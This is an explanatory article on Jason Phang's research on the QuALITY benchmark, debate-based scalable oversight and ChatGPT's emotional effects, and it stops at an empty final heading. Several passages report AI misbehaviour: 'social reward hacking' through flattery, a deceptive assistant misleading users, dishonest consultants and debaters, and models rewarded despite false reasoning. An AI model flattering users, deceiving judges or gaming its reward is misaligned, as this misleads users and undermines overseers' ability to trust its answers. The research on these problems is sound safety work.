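# Jason Phang's Research on Language Model Evaluation, Human Feedback and Oversight

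## Jason Phang's career and the background to the three studies

Jason Phang is a machine-learning researcher who works on language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Phang earned a PhD at New York University, helped build freely available models and testing software with the volunteer research group EleutherAI, and had joined OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, by July 2024. Between 2021 and 2023, Phang co-authored three related lines of work: QuALITY, a test of whether models can read long documents; a pair of experiments on whether opposing arguments help people judge answers they cannot check; and a method for bringing human preferences into a model's training from the start. Other researchers were the first authors on all of these papers.

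Before graduate school, Phang studied mathematics, economics and statistics at the University of Chicago and worked as a quantitative researcher at the investment firm AQR Capital Management, according to the NYU Center for Data Science's alumni page *Jason Phang*. Phang's doctoral advisers were Sam Bowman, Kyunghyun Cho and Krzysztof Geras. The research ranged from language processing to medical imaging, and dblp's bibliography page *Jason Phang* includes two 2021 papers on breast-cancer screening. By the fifth year of the doctorate, Phang was also a research lead at EleutherAI, according to Underline's *Jason Phang*, Phang's own biography on a conference-video site. The July 2024 paper *Large Language Models as Misleading Assistants in Conversation* lists Phang's affiliation as OpenAI. LLMpeople's *Jason Phang*, a third-party directory entry last reviewed in March 2026, describes Phang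 as a research scientist there.

### How language models learn, and how people check them

A language model learns to write by predicting text. Engineers split a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the network predicts each token from the ones before it by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a probability of 25% gives a penalty of about 1.39 and a probability of 90% gives about 0.11. The training program repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. This first and largest stage of training is called pretraining. The penalty doesn't depend on whether a sentence is true or decent, so a model learns to continue an insult or a popular falsehood as readily as an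 encyclopedia entry.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data for a particular purpose, such as answering questions politely. One widely used form is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score answers, so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer people will prefer. In the usual formula, a one-point gap means that people are expected to pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The program usually also penalizes the language model for drifting too far from where it began, because the reward model only approximates people's preferences, and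 with enough training the language model will find answers that score highly but that people would dislike. "Human feedback" in the broad sense also covers automatic scores that stand in for people's judgments.

Researchers mostly evaluate language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Benchmarks become less useful over time. *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (Vania, Htut and colleagues, 2021), which Phang co-authored, applied a statistical method for analysing individual test items to 29 datasets and 18 models, and found that several well-known benchmarks no longer separated strong models from one another. One remedy is to keep only the questions that an existing model, called the adversary, gets wrong. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), of which Phang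 was first author, tried three ways of doing this with 18 different adversaries. The tests became harder, but the ranking of the models under test could change with the choice of adversary, and one of the methods favoured questions on which human annotators disagreed. QuALITY instead measures difficulty by how well hurried human readers answer the questions.

Benchmarks and human feedback both depend on someone being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. A person comparing two summaries of a book they have not read will tend to reward the one that sounds better, and training on that choice teaches the model to sound better. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) start from the problem that question-answering systems can give plausible false answers without evidence, which is worst where people cannot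 readily check them. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI in such cases. Testing these methods requires questions that the experimenters can grade but the human judge cannot. Experimenters can easily get such questions from a long story that the judge has not read.

### Open models and shared tests

Much of Phang's other work produced resources for other researchers. EleutherAI began in July 2020, when a group made up largely of software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields set out to make a public counterpart to GPT-3, a model whose parameters OpenAI had not released. They assembled The Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of training text from varied sources; Phang is seventh of the twelve authors on its paper. The group then used The Pile to train a model with 20 billion parameters, which Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) describe in *GPT-NeoX-20B*.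 Phang was one of that paper's 17 authors. The group released the model's parameters along with the training and evaluation code, and believed it to be the largest model of its type that anyone could download at the time.

A language model's benchmark score depends on how the tester words the question, how many worked examples come before it, and how a program extracts the answer from the model's output. Two teams that make these choices differently can report different scores for the same model. EleutherAI's evaluation software, the LM-Eval-Harness, puts many benchmarks in one codebase so that these choices are visible and the same for everyone. Phang co-wrote the software and a 2024 paper with 30 authors that grew out of this kind of work, *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*.

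The bias test *BBQ* came from the NYU side. Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2022) wrote its questions by hand, covering nine social dimensions, including gender, and put each kind of question in two settings. In the first, the passage does not contain the answer. If it mentions an old man and a young man and the question is which of them is forgetful, the right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks the old man is relying on a stereotype. In the second, the passage does contain the answer, and the test is whether the stereotype overrides it. The models often fell back on stereotypes in the first setting. In the second, they were up to 3.4 percentage points more accurate when the correct answer matched the stereotype than when it contradicted it, and for most models the gap widened to over five points on questions about gender. Without this design, a single accuracy figure would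 have hidden most of these differences.

### Phang's case for research in public

Phang's fullest published statement of opinion, written with others, is about how to do research. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) argue in *EleutherAI* that full openness requires doing research in public as well as publishing papers, code and models at the end of a project. EleutherAI worked on a Discord chat server that anyone could join. Most channels were open to all, and anyone who called themselves a member was one. People there could read about plans, implementation details, failed experiments and half-supported guesses. Because nearly everything happened in writing rather than on video calls, newcomers could search the history and catch up.

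They attribute several benefits to this. Outsiders working on similar problems offered advice. Ideas quickly turned into experiments, which encouraged people to take discussion seriously. Some people with little background in computer science became core contributors or led projects within weeks. They compare the approach to open-source software, where many people read the code and any of them might catch a mistake.

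The paper is an insiders' account, and its evidence is anecdotal, as it acknowledges about the newcomers' stories. EleutherAI also had computing resources and money from several companies and donors, so its success does not by itself show that openness was the cause. Phang and his co-authors are frank about the drawbacks, though. Volunteers lost interest and left work undone or late. Other groups could take an idea from the server and publish it first without giving credit, a loss that Phang and his co-authors judged acceptable.

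Dual-use research, which can do harm as well as good, is the harder case. EleutherAI gave serious thought to its major releases, but Phang and his co-authors concede that they could not scrutinize every public conversation as closely and relied on community norms instead. This looks like the weakest point in their argument, because norms can restrain people who post but do very little about strangers who only read. The group's founding worry, that the dangers of large models would stay hidden if only companies could examine them, weighs in favor of openness. Phang and his co-authors mention in passing that this research could affect the development of AI systems "which might contribute to catastrophic or even existential risks". No extended statement by Phang on AI risk has come to light. He co-authored a 2022 survey of language researchers' opinions on such questions, but its results are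 the respondents' views.

### The studies of emotional use of ChatGPT

At OpenAI, Phang began studying how regular conversation with a chatbot affects the user, a question that can't be scored against an answer key. Advanced Voice Mode, which lets users talk with ChatGPT aloud in real time, prompted the work. Outside testers with early access thanked the chatbot more often and told it "I'll miss you" when testing ended, according to a press account, MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab announced two linked studies in March 2025, in *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT*. Phang is first author of *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), which analyses real conversations, and a co-author of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape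 Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which reports a randomized trial.

This work is also relevant to human feedback, because Phang and colleagues discuss "social reward hacking", in which a model gets better ratings by flattering or mirroring its users. A user may sincerely prefer such answers and still be worse off after a month of them, and a rating collected at the end of one conversation would not measure that harm.

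For the conversation study, the team wrote 25 automatic classifiers, each a set of instructions for a language model to look for one sign of emotional involvement. Five broad classifiers looked for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues and possible dependence. The system ran the other 20, which looked for narrower signs such as the chatbot using a pet name, only if a relevant broad classifier had found something. It made about 36 million classifications on over 3 million conversations, and no person read any of the conversations. This protected privacy but meant that nobody could investigate an odd result by reading the conversation behind it. The team had checked each classifier only against a small set of internal examples.

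They compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of Advanced Voice Mode on at least one day. Power users set off every classifier more often, in some cases more than twice as often. The spread within the power users was far wider. Among roughly 6,000 who spoke mainly English, most set off most classifiers rarely, for example in under 1% of conversations, while a small number in the top tenth did so in more than half. A survey with 4,076 responses found only small differences between the two groups, and in both a minority thought of ChatGPT as a friend. Only about 400 people had both survey answers and usable conversations, but those who called ChatGPT a friend also showed more emotional signs in what they wrote or said, so the classifiers were detecting something real, if roughly.

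None of this can show whether the chatbot changed anyone, so the researchers ran the trial to find out. They recruited 2,539 people and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 completed the trial. Each person was randomly assigned one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). This made nine groups, each with about 109 people who finished. Questionnaires measured loneliness, socializing with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

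The first analysis, which Phang and colleagues summarize, found that voice users did better than text users after adjustment for time spent. That adjustment is risky because people chose how long to talk after they knew which version they had, and comparing only people with similar usage can undo the balance that random assignment created. The later version of the trial paper, Fang, Liu and colleagues' *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), is the version to rely on, and it reports no significant effects from the assigned conditions. Heavier voluntary use was associated with worse outcomes, regardless of assigned group.

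That doesn't show that heavy use caused harm, because the trial didn't assign how much time participants spent with the chatbot. In the conversation paper, the correlation between time spent and change in socializing is −0.217, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation between people. People who socialized less at the start also tended to use the chatbot slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), so low socializing may partly explain heavier use. Overall, participants finished the month less lonely and socializing less, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so these changes might have happened anyway. Participants reported their own outcomes, and more than 60% of the recruits did not complete the study.

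The two studies gave different results for voice. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 ordinary conversations, most classifiers were triggered three to ten times as often in voice as in text. When the researchers assigned people to voice or text, that difference did not clearly reappear, and the text version of ChatGPT showed more emotional cues in its own messages than either voice version did. Phang and colleagues infer that people looking for emotional conversation choose voice, which would explain most of voice's apparent effect in the ordinary conversations.

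## A test of reading long documents

In December 2021, a New York University team released QuALITY ("Question Answering with Long Input Texts, Yes!"), a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 articles and stories. Most of the best language models of the time could take in only a few hundred words at once, and most reading tests used similarly short passages. Passages in RACE, a large collection of questions from school exams, average 322 tokens.

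The best-known test with long texts was NarrativeQA, which used whole books and film scripts. Its question writers worked from summaries, which mostly preserve who did what. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) point out in *QuALITY* that more than 60% of NarrativeQA's questions ask "what" or "who", and fewer than 10% ask for a reason. Many of its sources are also famous, so a model could have learned the plot from discussions in its training data. QuALITY's texts average 5,159 tokens, or about 25 minutes of reading. Three-quarters of them are stories from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and most of those are little-known science fiction. The rest are magazine articles and other nonfiction.

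### Writing and checking the questions

The team hired 22 freelance writers, half of whom had taught English or literature at the high school or college level. Two writers read each text in full, and each wrote ten questions about it, with four answer options per question.

Other workers then checked the questions in two ways. In speed validation, five people answered each question. They could study the question and the options for as long as they liked, but then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more seconds to choose an answer after the text disappeared. In untimed validation, three people (five for the development and test portions) read the whole text, answered the questions, and marked whether each one had a single best answer.

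The correct answer was the majority choice of the untimed readers and the writer together. The team kept a question if more than half of the untimed readers chose that answer and more than half found the question clear. Of 7,620 questions, 6,737 passed. The team also put 3,360 of these into QuALITY-HARD because most of their speed-validation answers were wrong.

Suppose a writer asks why the cook on a space freighter hides a letter from the captain. The correct option is C, that the cook is protecting the captain's brother, which a reader can work out only by combining two scenes that are far apart. Option A, that the cook fears dismissal, resembles a line near the word "letter". Four of five untimed readers choose C and one chooses A. Counting the writer's vote, C has five votes out of six. All five readers call the question clear, and it stays in the test. In speed validation, three people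 search for "letter", find the nearby line and choose A, while two choose C. The question is labelled HARD because fewer than half of them answered correctly, and a third correct answer would have made it EASY.

Writers earned $12.50 per text, plus a $1.20 bonus for each question that careful readers found clear and agreed on but hurried readers got wrong. They earned the bonus on about four questions in ten. Each question cost $9.10, including all the checking and the questions thrown out.

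A question can be hard under time pressure without requiring the whole text. Untimed readers estimated how much of the text each question required, and only 26.1% of their ratings for HARD questions were "at least a third" or more, compared with 21.7% for EASY ones. Readers agreed poorly on these estimates, so the small difference means little. Still, the ratings suggest that a typical HARD question depends on finding and understanding the right few paragraphs.

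### The first results

To measure human accuracy, the team gave 367 questions from 20 texts to new readers, three per question, and scored the majority answer. Only Phang and Angelica Chen are listed for the modeling work, which produced the machine scores. Phang is also listed for preparing the texts and writing the paper.

Most of the models were too small to process a whole story, so a retrieval step picked out about 300 words. The most successful retrieval method, DPR, converted the question and each sentence of the text into lists of numbers, then selected the sentences whose lists were closest to the question's. The answering model received those sentences in their original order. The best model was DeBERTaV3-large, a strong text-classification model at the time. All the models in this table had trained on RACE and then on QuALITY.

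| Who or what answered | Text available | All questions | HARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Whole text | 93.5% | 89.1% |
| DeBERTaV3-large | Sentences chosen by DPR | 55.4% | 46.1% |
| DeBERTaV3-large | Sentences chosen by fastText, a simpler word-matching method | 54.7% | 46.7% |
| DeBERTaV3-large | None | 43.3% | 38.2% |
| Longformer | Up to 4,096 tokens | 39.5% | 35.3% |
| Random guessing | None | 25% | 25% |

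People beat the best model by 38.1 percentage points, and by 42.4 on HARD. DeBERTaV3-large scored only 12.1 points higher with excerpts than with no text at all. Either the model used the excerpts poorly or the excerpts often lacked the answer. Longformer, designed for long inputs, could process most of a typical text but still scored below DeBERTaV3-large with no text.

Many of the questions can also be partly guessed, since the model scores 43.3% without the text. Wrong options may sound implausible, or writers may have habits that a model can learn. The team tried to limit the effect of such habits by having few writers contribute to both the training and test portions. Choosing the option that shares the most words with the text gets 26.6%, so that shortcut doesn't explain the model's score. Later QuALITY scores should therefore be compared with a baseline in the forties rather than with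 the 25% expected from random guessing. One way to allow for guessing is to subtract a third of a point for every wrong answer, so that random guessing scores zero on average. The model then scores 24.4 without the text and 40.5 with DPR excerpts, while people score 91.4.

To test how much better retrieval could help, the team also chose sentences for their similarity to the correct answer instead of the question. This raised the top score on the development set to 78.3%. People still scored about 15 points higher, so Pang and colleagues conclude that good excerpts alone are not enough. But the 78.3% is hard to interpret, because excerpts chosen this way give away the answer, and a model can learn to pick the option they most resemble. RoBERTa-base seems to have done this, since it scored 78.3% after training on QuALITY but only 53.4%, with DPR excerpts chosen in the same way, after training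 on RACE alone.

### Intermediate training

Training on RACE before QuALITY is an example of intermediate training, a method that Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018) introduced in *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, with Phang and Févry as equal first authors. The method adds fine-tuning on a related task with plenty of labeled examples between the usual steps of pretraining on ordinary text and fine-tuning on the target task. This gives the model practice at a similar skill, so it has less to learn from the target dataset, which may be small.

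In the 2018 experiments, this raised the average score of BERT, then a leading model, from 80.4 to 81.8 on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks. Most of the gain came from a few tasks. Accuracy rose from 70.1% to 80.1% on one that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another and has only 2,500 training examples. The gain was usually larger when the researchers cut the target data to 1,000 examples. A badly chosen middle task could lower scores. For example, training BERT to spot sentences with swapped words reduced its development-set average from 80.8 to 77.4. In a 2020 follow-up covering 110 pairs of tasks, Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues found that middle tasks requiring inference and reasoning tended to work best.

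The method suited QuALITY, which has only 2,523 training questions, compared with about 88,000 in RACE. With DPR excerpts, DeBERTaV3-large scored 49.0% after training on QuALITY alone, 53.0% after RACE alone, and 55.4% after RACE followed by QuALITY. So most of the benefit came from RACE's school exams, even though their passages are less than a tenth as long as QuALITY's. The gain was larger for RoBERTa-large, which scored 26.2% with QuALITY alone, barely above chance, and 51.4% with RACE first. The 2018 study had found a similar effect, with fewer training runs collapsing when a model was first trained on an intermediate task.

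### Why hurried people set the difficulty

Pang and colleagues describe speed validation as adversarial test-building that uses people instead of a model. They made this change because models did so badly on QuALITY that a writer could have learned almost nothing from a model's error about whether a question was good. A writer can also reason about what another person would miss in 45 seconds, and questions chosen to defeat one model might not be a fair test of others.

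Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) had examined that last risk in their study of adversarial tests, a paper first released a month before QuALITY. Their main experiments used a filtering method called AFLite. The adversary model converts each question into a list of numbers, and many simple classifiers train on those lists. A program then removes the test questions that enough of the classifiers get right, and the process repeats until few questions qualify for removal. The team applied this filter with each adversary to four existing tests, then ran all 18 models on the remaining questions.

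On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, while random guessing would score about 33%. The scores were now so close that a few questions could change the models' order, which helps explain the unstable rankings. Phang and colleagues note that some of this instability would be expected on any test hard enough to push every model towards chance.

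The unfairness to particular models is harder to excuse. A tested model almost always dropped several places in the ranking when it came from the same pretrained model as the adversary, and it never rose. Stronger adversaries also increased the bias towards disputed questions, some of which may have had wrong labels.

Speed validation does not favor one model over another, because it uses no models. It only partly deals with disputed questions, and ambiguity is probably part of what makes a question HARD. Untimed readers had to agree on an answer, but they called HARD questions clear slightly less often than EASY ones (92.8% against 95.1%), and human accuracy was lower on HARD questions (89.1% against 97.0%).

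The same question would also have been more likely to be labeled HARD in an early round than in a late one, because speed-validation accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last. Workers probably got better at searching. Still, models scored lower on HARD questions in nearly every setup, including most of those that gave them no text to skim.

### Scores since 2022

Scores rose quickly once general-purpose models could process a whole story. On Pang and colleagues' official leaderboard, the top machine score rose from 55.4% in December 2021 to 62.3% in May 2022. In June 2023, a Stanford system that combined GPT-4 with retrieval reached 82.6%. The best entry, from September 2024, scored 83.1% overall and 77.3% on HARD. Nobody has updated the leaderboard since, so it has no scores for the much stronger models of 2025 and 2026.

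QuALITY is no longer much use for comparing leading models. Some of the gap to 93.5% that remained in 2024 was probably due to disputed questions, and models released since have had little room to improve. *PEEK* (2026), a study of how AI agents handle long material, rejected QuALITY as too short and too easy, noting that even small models score over 70%. A text of five thousand tokens was far too long for most models in 2021, but a current model can read the whole text and answer in one step.

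A model could also score well from memory. The Gutenberg and Slate texts were public before QuALITY existed, and Pang and colleagues released them in full alongside the questions. They also released the correct answers for the training and development portions, keeping only the test answers private. Anyone who collects web pages to train a model could easily pick up the texts and many of the answers.

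Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, made an indirect check by asking models QUALITY's questions with only the title and author of each text. GPT-4 got 51.3% right, compared with 86.1% when it had the text. The older GPT-3.5 got 44.8% without the text and 72.6% with it. They concluded that the texts were obscure enough for their purposes. Their 4,609 questions match the training and development portions combined. The answers to those portions are public, but GPT-4 had evidently not memorized most of them. It may still have seen the texts. Its 51.3% is eight points above what DeBERTaV3-large got by guessing in 2021, and the difference could be better guessing, some memory, or both. The result also can't be extended to models trained later, after the dataset had been online for years.

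### Testing what models learn from further training

Wang, Pang and colleagues, including Phang, built a companion to QuALITY called SQuALITY (2022) by paying writers to read and summarize the same kind of stories. They found that automatic scores were a poor guide to a summary's quality. Other researchers have reused QuALITY's questions to study debate and misleading assistants.

The largest new use of QuALITY is to test whether a model can learn facts from further training and then answer questions without seeing the text. Companies want this for private documents that are too few to teach a model much through ordinary training. Yang and colleagues took 265 QuALITY texts, about 1.3 million tokens, and added the title and author to each question so that it made sense on its own. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, answered 39.5% of the questions correctly before training on the texts themselves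 and did slightly worse afterward.

They then had GPT-4 list the people, places and ideas in each text and write new passages about how pairs and groups of three were related. Training on the resulting 455 million tokens raised Llama's score to 56.2%. The original model scored 60.4% when it could look up passages, so the extra training gave about 80% of the benefit of looking them up. They think the training worked because the new passages rearrange what the texts already contain. If one scene connects A to B and another connects B to C, a passage about A and C states a connection that the model might not otherwise learn. Yang (2026) made this work a chapter of the Stanford dissertation *Continually self-improving AI*, and *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) again uses QuALITY to compare training on generated text with looking passages up.

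Other work tests more compact kinds of memory. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) stores documents in small add-on sets of parameters and uses QuALITY's 115 development texts as one of its tests. *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* (2026) compresses the working data a model keeps about a text it has just processed. QuALITY suits this because each text has many questions, so a drop in accuracy gives a fairly detailed measure of what the compression lost. A model that has lost everything about a story can still score around 40% by guessing, so a fall from 71% to 60% is a bigger loss than it looks.

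In November 2026, Atmakuru and Goyal used QuALITY in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* to study how models pick up false beliefs. They taught six open models the texts, then trained them to reason before answering. The reward depended only on the final answer, so a correct answer earned it even when the reasoning contained false claims. An automatic judge checked the reasoning against the stories and found a false claim in 44% to 55% of the sentences.

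The researchers turned the false claims into multiple-choice questions and tested the models on them throughout training. After a model had been rewarded for an answer that included a false claim, it chose that claim 5.7 percentage points more often on average. For false claims about questions outside the training set, the increase was only 0.5 points. Atmakuru and Goyal assume that the models had not seen QuALITY in pretraining. This is doubtful for recent models, but the comparison doesn't depend heavily on the assumption, because the models generated the false claims themselves. They caution that choosing a false claim from a list doesn't mean a model would state it unprompted.

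## Debate experiments with human judges

Debate is a method of scalable oversight in which two sides argue for different answers and a less informed judge picks one. Phang co-authored two 2022 experiments that tested debate on QuALITY's questions with human judges. The arguments did not help in either experiment. Later researchers found a clear benefit on the same questions, mostly because they changed what the judge could see and what they compared debate with.

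### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks that people cannot check directly. Two AI agents receive a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each gains by exposing the other's errors. The judge may then recognize errors they would not have found alone.

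In one example debate, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has no reply that would change the judge's mind. Each side raises only the objection that matters most, so the judge never hears every fact about both places.

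Irving and colleagues also make a mathematical argument. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below one million, and the judge can only add and test whether a single number is prime. Alice must give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is false, at least one of those counts is false, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after about 20 splits they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test.

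In a debate with one statement each, Alice can win if there is a statement x about the question q that the judge H accepts whatever Bob's reply y, or in symbols, if ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). With enough turns and perfect players, a judge limited to fast computation can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The same judge checking a single agent's answer can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify.

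The debate proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say needs testing in each setting. In their own test, two agents argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing pixels to a program that saw nothing else. With six pixels, debate raised the program's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. However, the agents couldn't fake pixels, so they had less room to mislead than a person arguing in prose.

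### One round of arguments

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested debate with people as both debaters and judges in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They took questions from a draft of QuALITY and reduced each to two options, the correct answer and a wrong one that had tempted earlier readers. They hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for whichever option they were given. Each argument could have up to 500 characters and came with one to three snippets from the story. Writers earned 10 cents when a judge chose the answer they had defended if it was correct, and 50 cents if it was incorrect, since the false side is harder to argue. The team released 2,944 arguments, half for correct answers.

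The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They could study the question and options for as long as they liked, but had only 90 seconds with the story. In one condition, they had the story alone. In another, they also saw both writers' snippets and could click on one to find it in the story. In the third, they saw the arguments as well. Nobody judged the same question in more than one condition.

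One question is what clearly showed the humbleness of Si, a space pilot. The correct option is that Si doesn't realize he would count as a celebrity at the Kudos Room, an exclusive bar. The wrong option is his quaint behavior at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The writer defending the correct option quotes passages where Si marvels at a bar he had dreamed about in his spacecraft and looks disconcerted when a woman notices his space pin. The other writer quotes passages where Si chooses to retire on a small income and wishes for something "more tangible" than the watch, and concludes that he cares little for prestige.

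Both arguments are coherent and use real quotations. But the second writer's evidence shows that Si wants little money, not how he behaved at the banquet, and wishing for a better gift is not especially humble. The writers worked independently, so nobody pointed out these problems, and the judge had to notice them alone in 90 seconds.

Overall, judges did best with the story and snippets and worst with the story alone. The exact percentages are for groups of questions, sorted by which earlier readers had found the wrong option tempting. About half the questions are in the table's first row.

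| Who found the wrong option tempting | Story | Story and snippets | Story, snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hurried and careful readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

In every subset, judges who saw arguments were 1.6 to 4.6 percentage points less accurate than judges who saw only the snippets. They were still more accurate than judges who had only the story. Each side chose its snippets to support its case, so judges who saw only the snippets were already seeing part of a debate. The experiment therefore mainly tested whether the writers' prose added anything to their evidence.

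The judges may not have read the arguments closely. The median judge finished in 57 seconds with arguments, compared with 54 seconds with snippets alone. Two full-length arguments come to roughly 170 words, so many judges must have skimmed them or read them instead of searching the story. In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, 21 said they mistrusted and ignored the arguments, some from the start and others after being misled. Another 51 said they used them, and the two groups did about equally well. Judges also leaned toward longer arguments, choosing an option 1.2 percentage points more often for every ten extra words, although correct arguments were no longer than incorrect ones.

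The paper's title is broader than its conclusion. Parrish and colleagues describe the study as limited in scope and "not strong evidence against the broad potential usefulness" of debate. They suspected that part of the problem was that the writers worked independently, and suggested letting each side answer the other.

### A second round

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, tested that suggestion by hiring new writers to argue against the existing arguments. For a question about an alien ship, one writer pointed out that the story never mentions the bounty hunters that the wrong answer depended on. Judges of the question about Si had no such counter-argument to help them.

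The team tried out 32 judges and kept the 16 who did best. These judges decided once before seeing the counter-arguments and again after, with up to five minutes each time, and they could abstain. For comparison, they answered other questions with the story and snippets but no arguments. Under the simple pay scheme, which made abstaining worthwhile for anyone less than 60% sure, they got 74.8% right without arguments, 72.8% with arguments, and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. The differences were not statistically significant.

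When the team raised the threshold for answering to 75% confidence, judges abstained much more often. After the second decision, they had about 4.9 correct answers for every wrong one, with or without arguments. So the arguments also didn't help judges recognize when they were likely to be wrong.

Time pressure explains little of these results. The five-minute limit was roughly the time that the slower judges in a trial run had needed to read the first arguments and then consult the story. In a pilot for the single-turn study, raising the limit from 60 to 90 or 120 seconds made almost no difference. The lack of rebuttals also doesn't seem to be the main cause, although one written reply is much less than the open-ended exchange in the 2018 proposal. Poor writing is an unlikely cause too, because two raters gave a sample of the arguments an average score above 7 out of 10.

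The small number of judges is a more serious limitation. An experiment with 16 people could easily miss a real effect of a few points in either direction, so it is better evidence against a large benefit than against a small one. The result may also reflect the judges' access to the story and the kind of question they were answering. A hard QuALITY question usually depends on a few paragraphs, so once a snippet has pointed the judge to them, an argument may add little.

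### Judges who never see the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) withheld the story from their human judges, who saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. Most of the debaters were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. Judges could ask questions and decide when to stop, but they lost points for each extra round. The study compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single expert who has to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

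Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the human debaters with GPT-4-Turbo. For each turn, the model wrote 16 versions of its argument, and an automatic scorer picked the most persuasive. Human and model judges read three rounds of debate without access to the story. This table gives the judges' accuracy in the two studies, where guessing between two options would score 50%.

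| Debaters or consultant | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2023) | People | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
| GPT-4 (2023) | People | 78% | 80% | Not tested |
| GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | Language models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

The ten-point advantage in the first row is barely statistically significant, and the team added consultancy several months after debate, so the conditions were not perfectly matched. Debate had no advantage with GPT-4, partly because GPT-4 was bad at misleading judges. When it argued for the wrong answer as a consultant, judges still chose correctly 87% of the time, whereas dishonest human consultants misled them in 40% of cases. Khan and colleagues found that judges were less accurate with more persuasive consultants but more accurate with more persuasive debaters, which is a hopeful sign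 that debate could keep working as models improve.

*Large Language Models as Misleading Assistants in Conversation* (2024), which Phang co-authored, tested the effect of one-sided help on a reading task, with language models standing in for human users. Their accuracy was up to 23 percentage points lower with a deceptive assistant than with a truthful one.

Michael and colleagues suggest three explanations for why they found a benefit from debate when the earlier studies had not: their debates had no fixed length, judges could ask questions, and judges could not search the story. Results from 2024 favor the third explanation. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions, and that extra rounds did not help model judges.

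*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared the methods on nine tasks, using only model judges. Debate beat consultancy throughout. It clearly beat the judge answering alone only on tasks where the article was hidden from the judge, and even there the weakest judge gained nothing. Giving judges the article worked better than debate. On text questions where judge and debaters had the same information, debate gave little or no advantage to judges somewhat weaker than the debaters.

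The results also depend on what debate is compared with. The studies that Phang co-authored compared arguments with snippets from both sides, while the later ones compared debate with a single expert or with no help. Khan and colleagues also ran a test much like the earlier comparison, using model judges, and got a similar result. The judges were more accurate when they saw only both sides' quotations than when they also saw the arguments, which gave the dishonest side more chances to mislead.

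In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small model to win debates against copies of itself on QuALITY-HARD questions. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on earlier judgments, saw only the quotations and arguments. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, while training consultants to be persuasive produced no such gain. But "double consultancy", where the judge reads two independent cases side by side, closed most of the accuracy gap between ordinary consultancy and debate. Double consultancy uses the same format as the single-turn study, except that the judge cannot see the story.

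These results suggest that most of debate's advantage on QuALITY comes from judges seeing evidence chosen by both sides, and less from rebuttal. If so, the early and late studies largely agree, because the snippets in the single-turn study helped, and judges who could search the story had less need for anything more. Showing human judges only the quotations, without the story, would test this directly.

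### Debate without a hidden text

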